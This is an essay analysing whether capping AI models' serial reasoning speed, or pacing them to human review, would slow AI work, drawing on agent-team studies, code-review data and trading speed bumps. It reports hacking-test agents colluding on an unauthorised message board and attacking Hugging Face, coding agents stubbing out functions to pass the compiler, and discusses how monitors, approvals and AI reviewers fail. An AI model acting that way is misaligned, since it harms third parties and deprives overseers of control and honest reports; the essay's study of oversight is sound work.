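An ordinary leading model runs at about ten times human pace. If a tenth of the job must be done step by step, no number of capped copies can quite catch up with one uncapped copy. If only a twentieth must be, 19 capped copies can match it.

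An uncapped competitor can use many copies too. Suppose two developers each have hardware that produces 50,000 tokens a second. One runs 1,000 copies at 50 tokens a second, and the other, under a cap, runs 10,000 copies at 5. If the work is perfectly divisible, they finish at the same time. If 95% of it can be divided (p = 0.95), the capped developer takes 9.8 times as long, because both developers spend nearly all their time on the undivided part, which the capped one runs at a tenth of the speed. Even at p = 0.999, the capped developer takes 5.5 times as long. Running more copies can therefore undo much of a cap's effect in absolute terms but still leave the developer far behind an uncapped competitor.

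The formula leaves out the time it takes to coordinate the work. One copy has to hand out the parts, and the others have to read each other's results. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra copy adds 0.01 percent of the original job's time, which would be 36 seconds on a 100-hour job. At p = 0.95, 1,000 copies would then be only 6.6 times as fast as one. The fastest team would have about 97 copies and would be about 14 times as fast as one.

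The parts are rarely equal, either. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), which trains teams of research agents, points out that a team must wait for its longest branch. Adding subagents (helpers that a main agent starts) does not shorten that branch. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran more subagents at once than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but did not save more time.

### Work that has to go in order

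Some work is hard to divide among many workers. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy Sudoku at once, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so extra people mostly wait. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, not just more parallel computation.

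Liu and colleagues take their definition from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes one person 999 additions. With 500 helpers adding pairs of numbers at the same time, it takes ten rounds. A problem counts as parallel if the number of rounds grows slowly, no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the input's size, while the number of helpers grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Any other problem counts as inherently serial.

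One example from Liu and colleagues is Rule 110, which repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells according to eight simple rules. There is no known general way to find the thousandth row without working through the rows before it. Predicting the paths of many colliding balls is similar. Liu and colleagues also list sequential decisions and mathematical questions, though they present the list as a hypothesis. The theory rests on the widely held but unproven belief that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently are inherently serial.

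A serial-speed cap has a firmer basis than a comparison with human reading speed. A forward pass runs one layer after another, so it can carry out only a fixed number of dependent steps. A model takes more steps by writing more tokens, and the cap limits how many it can take per second. Running more copies adds parallel computation without raising that limit. Parallel copies can sometimes replace sequential steps, but the number of copies required often grows exponentially and would soon exceed what any data centre could run.

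Tokens per second may overstate the reasoning speed of diffusion models such as Mercury 2. Liu and colleagues prove that a diffusion model with a fixed-depth network cannot solve inherently serial problems, however many times it refines its draft. A cap on tokens per second might therefore be stricter than necessary for such a model.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge two limits of the theory. It concerns the hardest cases of a problem, while the cases that come up in practice may be easy to divide. An approximate answer may also be good enough, and many copies may find one quickly. The value of p for a real job can't be derived from the theory, so it has to be measured experimentally.

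### One long line of reasoning or several short ones

A simple way to use extra copies is to give them all the same question and let them vote. Researchers have compared this with letting one copy keep working on its answer, and their results conflict.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The models made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens each, either in parallel or in sequence, with each sequential attempt building on the earlier ones. Both methods had the same token budget. The sequential method did better in 43 of 45 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in one. The largest gap came from Qwen3-235B on a 2025 mathematics contest, where it scored 76.7 percent with six sequential attempts and 30.0 percent with six parallel ones. That contest has only 30 questions, so the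 gap is 14 questions.

Gu, De and colleagues found the reverse in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), on the same contest and on 167 programming problems. They tested Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and smaller models derived from DeepSeek R1. Parallel attempts did better than the same number of sequential ones, mainly because a model that could see its previous answer tended to repeat it. On one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program in its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts. Adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code to the prompt made no significant difference, so prompt length did not explain the gap.

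The two results can be reconciled. Sharma and Chopra limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, which is short for contest mathematics. Many parallel attempts may have run out of tokens before reaching an answer, while a sequential attempt could continue from where the previous one stopped. Gu and colleagues let each attempt run as long as the model wanted. They also matched the number of answers rather than the number of tokens, and the sequential attempts used fewer tokens. A model probably needs one line of reasoning long enough to finish the problem, and beyond that it gains more from starting over than from rereading its own answer.

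If so, running more copies cannot replace the line of reasoning itself. At human pace, a 20,000-token attempt takes 67 minutes. Running a hundred copies makes it more likely that one of them is right, but each copy still takes 67 minutes.

Running several copies can save some of that time if the developer accepts whichever finishes first. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest of several attempts at a question was 25 to 50 percent shorter than a random one, and usually more accurate. This would cut the 67 minutes to between 33 and 50, which is useful but far short of a tenfold saving.

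Voting also works poorly on tasks with many dependent steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 on such tasks. Voting among quick answers helped slightly, but far less than letting the model reason before each step, even though both methods used about the same number of tokens.

### Teams against single agents

Besides voting, agents in a team can take different parts of a job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. In the first kind, the agents worked independently and software joined their results. In the second, a coordinator directed the agents, and in the third, they debated as equals. The fourth used both a coordinator and debate. Single agents received more rounds of reasoning so that their total budget equalled a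 team's.

| Task | Change in score from a single agent, worst to best team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory filings while another searches the news. With a coordinator, the average score rose from 0.349 to 0.631. Making an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft. The teams gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory. They spent much of their budget on messages.

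Coordination added between 58 percent (independent agents) and 515 percent (the mixed design) to the work a single agent needed. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Their statistical model explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance, so the threshold is a rough guide. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for questions that require combining several facts. With the same number of reasoning tokens, a single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, unless the single agent had trouble using the text it was given.

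Equal budgets are a fair test of efficiency, but a developer trying to get round a speed cap would pay for more copies. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) did not hold the budget equal in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol to build 30 Python libraries from written descriptions and to rebuild 30 programs while comparing its work with a running copy of the original. The model worked alone or as a main agent that could start up to 20 subagents at once. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) also timed its agents, which explored in simulation and then wrote a program for a robot to make toast.

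| Task | One agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Python libraries (Lyu and colleagues) | 26.6 minutes; passed 67.7% of tests | 19.3 minutes; 70.6% |
| 30 rebuilt programs (Lyu and colleagues) | 39.3 minutes; 76.2% | 40.2 minutes; 77.4% |
| Robot toast with Claude Code | 13.7 hours; score 63.3 | Four agents: 4.9 hours; 92.2 |
| Robot toast with Codex | 14.2 hours | Two agents: 9.2 hours; same score |

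The library teams finished 1.4 times as fast as single agents, at 3.8 times the cost. If about eight agents shared the work throughout, the speed-up formula gives a divisible share of only 30 percent, and even unlimited copies would not have made the job 1.5 times as fast. The two Codex agents were 1.5 times as fast as one, which implies a divisible share of 70 percent and a maximum speed-up of about 3.4 times. Both estimates are crude because they count coordination as indivisible work. The subagents also may not all have been busy at once, which would make the true share larger. Still, both limits are far below the tenfold speed-up a developer would need to undo a cap at human pace.

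Teams rebuilt the programs no faster than single agents did, because the tests needed a complete program. The teams wrote the file that connects the parts after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for a single agent. But each library test checked only one part, and after five minutes the library teams were passing 47 percent of the tests, compared with 17 percent for single agents.

Lyu and colleagues also found that newer models gained less from working in a team. On 16 hard programs, using subagents raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 8.8 percentage points but raised GPT-6.1 Sol's by 2.8. The newer model checked its own work for longer before stopping. A single GPT-5.6 Sol agent gained 6.7 of the 8.8 points when given a one-sentence instruction to start by examining the original program.

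Searches for one good result among many candidates seem to suit large teams better. *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) had agents look for materials models with a particular quantum property. A campaign with 18 searching agents reached a best score of 10.56 in 2.0 hours, and one with 48 reached 10.76 in 1.0 hour. Another 18-agent campaign reached only 4.39 in 3.3 hours, so luck or set-up mattered a great deal. The agents did better together than in isolation, partly because they built on one another's findings.

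More agents do not guarantee a better search. *SoL-Pi* (2026) gave one agent and two teams of 20 workers two hours each to make a program run in fewer processor cycles. The single agent got it down to 1,333 cycles for $39. One team reached 1,366 for $82, while the other, with more efficient software around its workers, reached 1,127 for $60. The workers used a cheaper model than the single agent, and each set-up had only one run.

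### Whether serial speed is the decisive advantage

Some people who worry about rapid AI progress think serial speed is the most important advantage. In their view, each research idea depends on the result of the last one, so a thousand slow researchers can propose a thousand first ideas at once, but they all have to wait before anyone can propose the second. A company with enough hardware to train a leading model can also run many copies of it, so speed is what limits its research. At 100 times human speed, AI could do a century of theoretical work in a year, and some of that work could make the next system even faster.

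Sceptics answer that extra thinking time brings diminishing returns, as it does for chess programs. Research also has to wait for experiments. A developer who wants to test 10,000 new AI designs needs a large amount of computation however quickly the AI thinks. On this view, the first AIs to do research would contribute mostly through their numbers.

Faster thinking barely speeds up a project when most of the time goes to running experiments. But if checking an idea takes only a second, as it often does in mathematics or programming, an AI that thinks ten times as fast can finish in little more than a tenth of the time. A cap on serial speed would therefore cause the greatest slowdown in fields where a computer can check each step immediately.

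The experiments with teams support this view more than the idea that numbers can replace speed. Most teams saved little time on programming and did much worse than a single agent on planning. But these teams had at most about 20 agents and worked mostly on jobs that one agent could finish within hours, so they are weak evidence of what thousands of agents could do in a month. Hacking is a harder case for a cap because checks are quick and many agents can look for different weaknesses at once.

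### The attack on Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. The dates below come from that report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

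| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | An agent posts the first message; more than 50 agents join within hours |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end |
| 13 July | The attack ends |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had an intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack |
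| 21 July | OpenAI makes its involvement public |

The attack began three days after the first message and lasted about two days. If each agent had run at a tenth of the speed, the attack would have begun on about 7 August and ended on about 27 August. This assumes that the agents' own computation took up all of the original time, and that slower agents would have done the same things in the same order. OpenAI traced the real attack on 20 July. If it had found the slower agents on the same date, it could have stopped them about 18 days before the attack was due to begin.

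Some of the three days must have been spent waiting for programs and networks, which a cap would not slow. If computation took up a share s of the time, the slowdown would have made the preparations take 1 + 9s times as long. The attack would still have started after 20 July as long as s was more than a third.

The assumption about the date of discovery is much more doubtful. The alert on 19 July came from the agents' later activity on OpenAI's own systems, so slower agents would have set it off later. If the alert had required the same amount of activity, it would have come in late October, long after the attack. The slowdown would still have helped once somebody noticed. In the day between the alert and the discovery, the agents would have done only a tenth as much. Hugging Face's staff would also have had ten times as long to respond to each stage of the intrusion.

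More agents could have made up for part of the lost speed. At a tenth of the speed, 700 agents do as much work as 70 at full speed, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. Suppose ten times as many had joined, and half of the three days of preparation had been spent on steps that had to be done in order. Those steps would have taken ten times as long and the rest would have taken the same time as before, for a total of about 16 days instead of three.

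The effect also depends on why many runs ended on 12 July, which METR could not explain. If the agents had a time limit in hours, slowed agents would have reached it with a tenth of their work done, and the attack might never have started. If the limit was in tokens, they would have kept going ten times as long. A permanent slowdown would also delay the hacking tests that companies run to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. A test that now takes a week would take ten weeks.

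**A total-compute cap.** Aguirre's definition would have counted the agents as one system once their messages affected one another's work, but his ceiling of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would not have slowed them. If each of the 1,200 agents wrote 50 tokens a second, and the model needed 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token like the example model used earlier, their writing would have used 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about one eight-thousandth of the ceiling. With a model ten times as large, the agents would still have stayed far below the ceiling, even counting the text they read.

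To hold all 1,200 agents to roughly human pace, the cap would have to be 100,000 times lower, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That would allow 5,000 tokens a second in total, which the operator could use to run 100 agents at full speed. A hundred agents might still have found a way in, since more than 50 were already working together within hours of the first message. The cap would have narrowed their search without slowing any agent that kept running. It would also have forced OpenAI to run its tens of thousands of tests in small batches.

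**Review pacing.** A rule that every agent must stop once a day for a person to check its work could have exposed the message board on 9 July, two days before the attack. But there would be too much to read. At 50 tokens a second, 1,200 agents write about 5.2 billion tokens a day. A person reading for eight hours gets through 144,000, so reading everything would take 36,000 people. In METR's investigation, three people worked at OpenAI for six days with about 1,300 transcripts, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

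Reviewers could have concentrated on the message board if they had known about it. It held 70,000 messages and files from five days, or about 14,000 a day. Fifteen people could have looked at them all, spending 30 seconds on each. Automatic monitors could also have flagged suspicious agents for people to check. OpenAI favours faster monitoring and has called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", although it also delayed some large training runs after the incident.

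More time to read would not have been enough if reviewers had misjudged what they saw. An internal team had noticed agents using an earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, according to OpenAI's technical report, staff investigated an alert, linked it to agents using a message board during a hacking test, and advised that the test did not need to stop. Under review pacing, the agents would by default have waited for permission to continue, but the same staff, with the same understanding of the risk, might well have given it.

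## Holding AI-written code to the pace of human review

Software companies already have people check AI work, so they are the best place to see how review pacing works in practice. Programmers group related edits into a pull request, a proposed change that joins the main program once somebody approves it. If every change needs a person's approval, the reviewers set the pace of the project, however fast the agents write.

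Suppose a team's agents submit 25 changes a day and its reviewers can check 10. The backlog then grows by 15 a day. After 20 working days, 300 changes are waiting, and the reviewers would need another 30 days to clear them even if the agents stopped. The team has a few ways to respond:

- It can hold the agents to 10 changes a day, which leaves them idle 60 percent of the time.
- It can add reviewers, though it would need two and a half times as many.
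- It can check less, by spending 40 percent as long on each change or by approving 15 of the 25 unread.

Holding back output or adding reviewers keeps the cap in place. Checking less removes it, even if somebody still has to click "approve".

Running more copies of the model does not get around a limit set by the pace of human review. If the agents submitted 50 changes a day, the reviewers would still check only 10, and the backlog would grow by 40 a day. Submitting bigger changes is a more effective way around the limit, because a cap on the number of changes does not restrict their size.

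Some open-source projects limit the contributions they take in. The programmer Armin Ronacher cites Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people it does not yet trust and takes "OSS" (open-source software) vacations. A volunteer project can turn work away, but a company that has just paid for AI tools wants the extra output. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, the software developer Julien Danjou (2026) reports that engineers at his company each submitted 1.3 changes per working day in 2023 and 2.7 in 2026, and every change still needs a human review.

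### How one company absorbed twice the code

The most detailed record comes from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

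| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Some of that increase reflects company-wide trends, so He and colleagues also compared developers with others at the company in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made a given developer 1.46 times as productive by this measure. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain effects.

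They describe the results as an upper envelope, meaning roughly the best a company could expect. This company was young and keen on AI, did not limit spending on AI tools, and had many new projects. In code from before 2022, the gain was only about 12 percent and could have been due to chance.

Reviewers could not keep up because the total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, doubling the load on each reviewer. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Among changes that got a written comment, the slowest tenth had taken at least 63 hours to go from first edit to acceptance, and this rose to at least 114 hours at the peak. The company brought its overall times down again by sending fewer changes through careful review.

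These figures allow a rough estimate of how much output the company would have lost by holding code to the pace of human review. The share of changes with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent while the total grew by a factor of 3.1, so the number of commented changes grew by a factor of about 1.7. If the company had kept the old share, and its reviewers had commented on no more changes than they did, its total output could have grown only by that same factor of 1.7, leaving it with about 46 percent fewer changes than it ended up with. Under the company's actual practice, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

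Code quality did not visibly decline under the thinner checks. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of all changes, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones. They see the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures do not cover outages or code that will be hard to maintain.

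Figures from the company Faros are less reassuring. *Agentic Code Review*, by the engineer Addy Osmani, reports Faros's finding that incidents per pull request more than tripled and that pull requests merged with no review rose by 31 percent. Osmani notes that Faros, which sells to software teams, has a commercial interest in the subject. He finds the rise in unreviewed code the hardest figure to dismiss, because reviewers fell behind and merging unread code became normal without anyone deciding to stop reviewing.

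### Far more code, slightly more software

The 46 percent is a loss of code changes, and users may not notice most of it. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Developers using all three kinds of tool (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of edits), but published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users install.

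Demirer and colleagues think human work later in the process holds back the gains. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. For a single stage of work in which both inputs count equally (an assumption made here to keep the sums simple), an elasticity of 0.25 gives

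Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of AI-written code raises output by 21 percent. Ten times the starting amount raises it by 26 percent, and even an unlimited amount raises it no further. Slowing the AI from ten times the original rate to twice the original rate would therefore reduce output by about 4 percent.

On these assumptions, capping how fast AI writes code reduces output little as long as people remain the bottleneck. But that bottleneck also gives companies a strong reason to remove people from the process. In an MIT Sloan article, Demirer advises looking for where staff spend too much time and seeing whether AI can take over, and review is an obvious candidate.

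The study does not show that review in particular is the bottleneck. Developers may also publish few releases because they have few ideas that users want. Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces have had more new apps since mid-2025, but total use of apps during their first three months has not risen.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, the engineer who created Bun, went much further than the company that He and colleagues studied. Bun runs JavaScript code outside a web browser, and Anthropic bought it in 2025. Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude running at the busiest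 times. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first translation in about two days. None of it worked at that stage. They spent the rest of the time repairing it, mostly against checks that a computer could run:

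1. One copy of Claude translated or repaired a piece of code.
2. At least two other copies looked for faults in it. They saw the change but not the first copy's reasoning, and their instructions told them to assume the code was wrong.
3. Another copy made the corrections.
4. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them.
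5. The agents then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed failures until every test passed on six kinds of computer. On one of these, the tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

Sumner himself worked mostly on the process. He spent three hours agreeing on translation rules with Claude and read through them before the agents started. He watched the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. When they began replacing difficult functions with empty ones to get code past the compiler, he told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a long excuse. Before merging the result, he confirmed that the tests were actually running, tried the program himself and compared much of the old and new code side by side, though he did not read all of the new code.

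He could not have done so in the time. The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which would take one person about 19 years to read, working eight hours a day. The finished change added about a million lines. At an assumed ten tokens a line, reading only those would take 70 working days. Careful review is slower than reading prose, but even at a third of the speed, one reviewer could have finished in 210 working days, well under the three years of labour that Sumner estimates for doing the job by hand. Requiring a person to review every added line would have removed most of the gain in speed but kept much of the saving in labour.

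A serial-speed cap would have delayed the work far less. At 5 tokens a second each, 64 copies could write 690 million tokens in 25 days. With time for tests and for the slow disk that held up the real project, the port might have taken a little over a month. The work split easily into 1,448 files, so more copies could have finished it sooner. The cap would have given Sumner about three times as long to watch, but he still could not have read everything.

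He knows of 19 faults that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one case, an agent had set a limit to a temporary value and labeled it as such in a comment. The tests and the AI reviewers missed this, and it cut the number of file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. A person reading that line would have had a good chance of noticing the comment. But the AI reviewers caught subtle errors that people often miss, such as code that freed memory while another part of the program was still using it.

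The new version went into Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, on 17 June, about five weeks after Sumner merged it. In July the programmer Simon Willison found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy of Claude Code and concluded that the port was running on millions of devices (Willison, 2026). Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

This is good evidence that tests can replace much of human review in a translation, where the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. New software has no such reference. Tests also check for faults that somebody anticipated, so code with a hidden back door might pass them all.

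### Whether waiting for approval protects anyone

Coding agents also pause while they work. By default, Claude Code used to ask for approval before changing a file or running a command, which looks like a direct form of review pacing. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Users approved 93 percent of the requests, according to data Anthropic published with the first version of auto mode. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argued that such approval was no longer a meaningful control. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The Decoder, reporting on another Anthropic study, says that new users had every request approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and that people give the agent more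 freedom as they gain experience.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Testing people with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 percent. Their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier that judges each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, and did not get worse over time.

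If people and the classifier made mistakes independently, having a person check whatever the classifier let through would raise the total from 89 percent to only about 90.5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, since it sells more when agents run longer without stopping. Still, a decline from 17 to 5 percent is what one would expect from a tired person doing a dull job. A slower agent would not fix this, because the testers could already stop each command and usually saw no reason to.

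Hyrax reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans an agent shows them for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of requests for single actions. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Pausing for review at a few real decisions probably works better than pausing at every step. However, an agent may depart from a plan after somebody approves it.

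Frequent pauses also slow work down. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out that a user who must approve every command cannot start a large task and walk away. In auto mode the classifier makes these decisions instead, and among business customers who adopted it, its users complete about 25 percent more pull requests. The most productive teams may have been the keenest to switch, so the pauses may reduce output by less than this figure suggests. Auto mode still goes back to asking a person if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

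### Samples, tests and AI reviewers

If people approve most things without thinking, it makes sense to save their attention for the changes that need it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews other people's pull requests for him, he checks each review before it goes out.

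Reviewers could also check a random sample of changes, such as 10 of the 25 daily changes in the example at the start. If they recognised a harmful change half the time they saw one, they would catch any given harmful change with a probability of 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent. If an agent made five such changes, the chance of catching at least one would be 67 percent. Sampling is therefore quite good at exposing an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but it is a poor defence against a single act that does all its damage at once, which is what worries people most about very capable AI.

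AI reviewers can check everything and keep pace with the agents. Their main weakness is that they tend to think alike. The evidence for this comes from another field, scientific peer review. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for two human reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 percent were correct. But a panel of three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel made.

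If code review works the same way, a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would, and the best arrangement uses both AI and human reviewers. The problem is worse if the model itself is the danger. In the Bun port, Claude reviewed code that Claude had written. That works well against honest mistakes, but if a model had learned to hide something from its developers, a copy of it might help hide it or fail to see anything wrong.

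A simpler objection is that tests and AI reviewers run at machine speed. They may well catch more faults than tired people do, but people no longer have time to understand what is happening or to object. Ronacher accepts that machines should review machine-written code before people see it. He adds that if machines cannot be held accountable, people still need to understand the output, and that takes as long as it ever did. A company that lets a change through after automatic checks alone no longer holds its code to the pace of human review and relies on monitoring instead. That may be a sensible trade for a website, but it gives up much more if the code will train or control the next AI system.

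### What buyers pay for speed

The blogger apenwarr claims that every layer of review makes work ten times slower. This is a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but if it is roughly right, one extra approval delays a project as much as slowing a model from 50 tokens a second to 5. Many companies accept such delays for important code, though they may be less willing to buy a slow model.

OpenAI and Anthropic sell fast modes, in which buyers pay extra (double, in OpenAI's case) to get the same model's answers sooner. This premium is a partial measure of the value lost when a model runs more slowly.

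Whether the faster service is worth its price depends on whether it saves developers time or only gets code to the review queue sooner. By April 2026 the company that He and colleagues studied was spending $856 per developer per month on Claude Code. At double the price, the same tokens would cost about $41 more per developer per working day. If the faster service saved each developer an hour of waiting a day, the extra $41 would probably be less than the developer earns in an hour. But the extra speed would be worth nothing if the code then joined a queue of 300 unreviewed changes.

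The same company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold in nine months, while changes per developer rose only 1.7 times. Each change cost about 12 times as much in tokens, yet the company kept paying for the extra output. A provider that capped its models at human pace could not expect to keep customers like this if a rival left its models uncapped.

Fast-mode prices are a poor measure of what customers would lose under the cap. They show what some customers will pay to go from an ordinary speed to a higher one, whereas a cap at human pace would slow customers from about 50 tokens a second to 5. For a developer who waits for each answer, a one-minute wait would become ten minutes. For an agent that works overnight on a change that someone will review in the morning, the cap may make no difference, provided the agent still finishes by then.

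### When the other side sets the pace

A cap on thinking speed does the most harm when someone else controls how much time there is. Cyber defence is the clearest case. Suppose an AI system needs 30,000 tokens of reasoning to work out that an alarm is real and which computer to disconnect. This takes 10 minutes at 50 tokens a second and 100 minutes at human pace. If the intruder needs an hour to reach the company's data, the capped system finishes 40 minutes too late. Requiring a person to approve the disconnection could add to the delay if the alarm came at night. Checks on card payments have the same problem, because shoppers will not wait for minutes.

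Much defensive work is less urgent. Since the port, Bun's developers have continuously run a program that feeds random input into the parts of Bun that read files, to find faults. It has made 100 billion attempts, and it passes any faults to Claude, which writes fixes. This has produced only about 15 pull requests, so people can review every fix without a queue forming, even though the search runs at full machine speed.

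That arrangement depends on nobody else finding the same faults first. An attacker with an uncapped model could search Bun's public code just as quickly and would have no reviewers to wait for. Governments could exempt defenders from a speed cap, but attackers and defenders give a model much the same task, reading a program to find its weak points. Telling them apart requires knowing who owns the system being examined, and a circuit that slows a chip has no access to that information.

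## Speed limits on trading machines

Stock and futures exchanges have deliberately slowed automated trading for years, and economists have measured the effects. High-speed computers do a large part of the trading and react within millionths of a second, so nobody can check each order before it takes effect. An exchange can halt all trading when prices move too fast, delay every order by a fixed time, or collect orders and match them in batches. These rules slow only the orders that reach the exchange, so traders' computers can still run at any speed.

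### Why traders pay for microseconds

Most exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. Market makers are firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share at slightly different prices, and they earn the gap, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares at $10.00, and a price change in a related market means they are now worth $10.05. The market maker sends a cancellation, while other firms send orders to buy at $10.00. If one of those orders arrives first, its sender gains five cents a share at the market maker's expense.

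The market maker usually loses this race, even if it is as fast as everyone else. Among ten equally fast traders, the market maker is trying to withdraw its offer and the other nine are trying to take it, so it loses nine times out of ten. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives the probability of losing as (N − 1)/N for N traders. Economists call these losses adverse selection costs, and market makers recover them by charging everyone a wider spread.

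Trading firms spend heavily to be first. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) mentions a private cable project from 2010 that cost $300 million and saved about three milliseconds between Chicago and New York. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) found that such spending had only raised the speed a firm needed to take trading opportunities, without making those opportunities smaller or rarer.

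Other investors may gain nothing from the extra speed. According to research cited in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), market depth (the number of shares on offer near the current price) fell when the Nasdaq exchange cut its processing time from microseconds to nanoseconds.

### The five-second halt of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC, which regulates futures, and the SEC, which regulates shares. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

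| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically halts the contract for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes; the price steadies and soon starts to rise |
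| About 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

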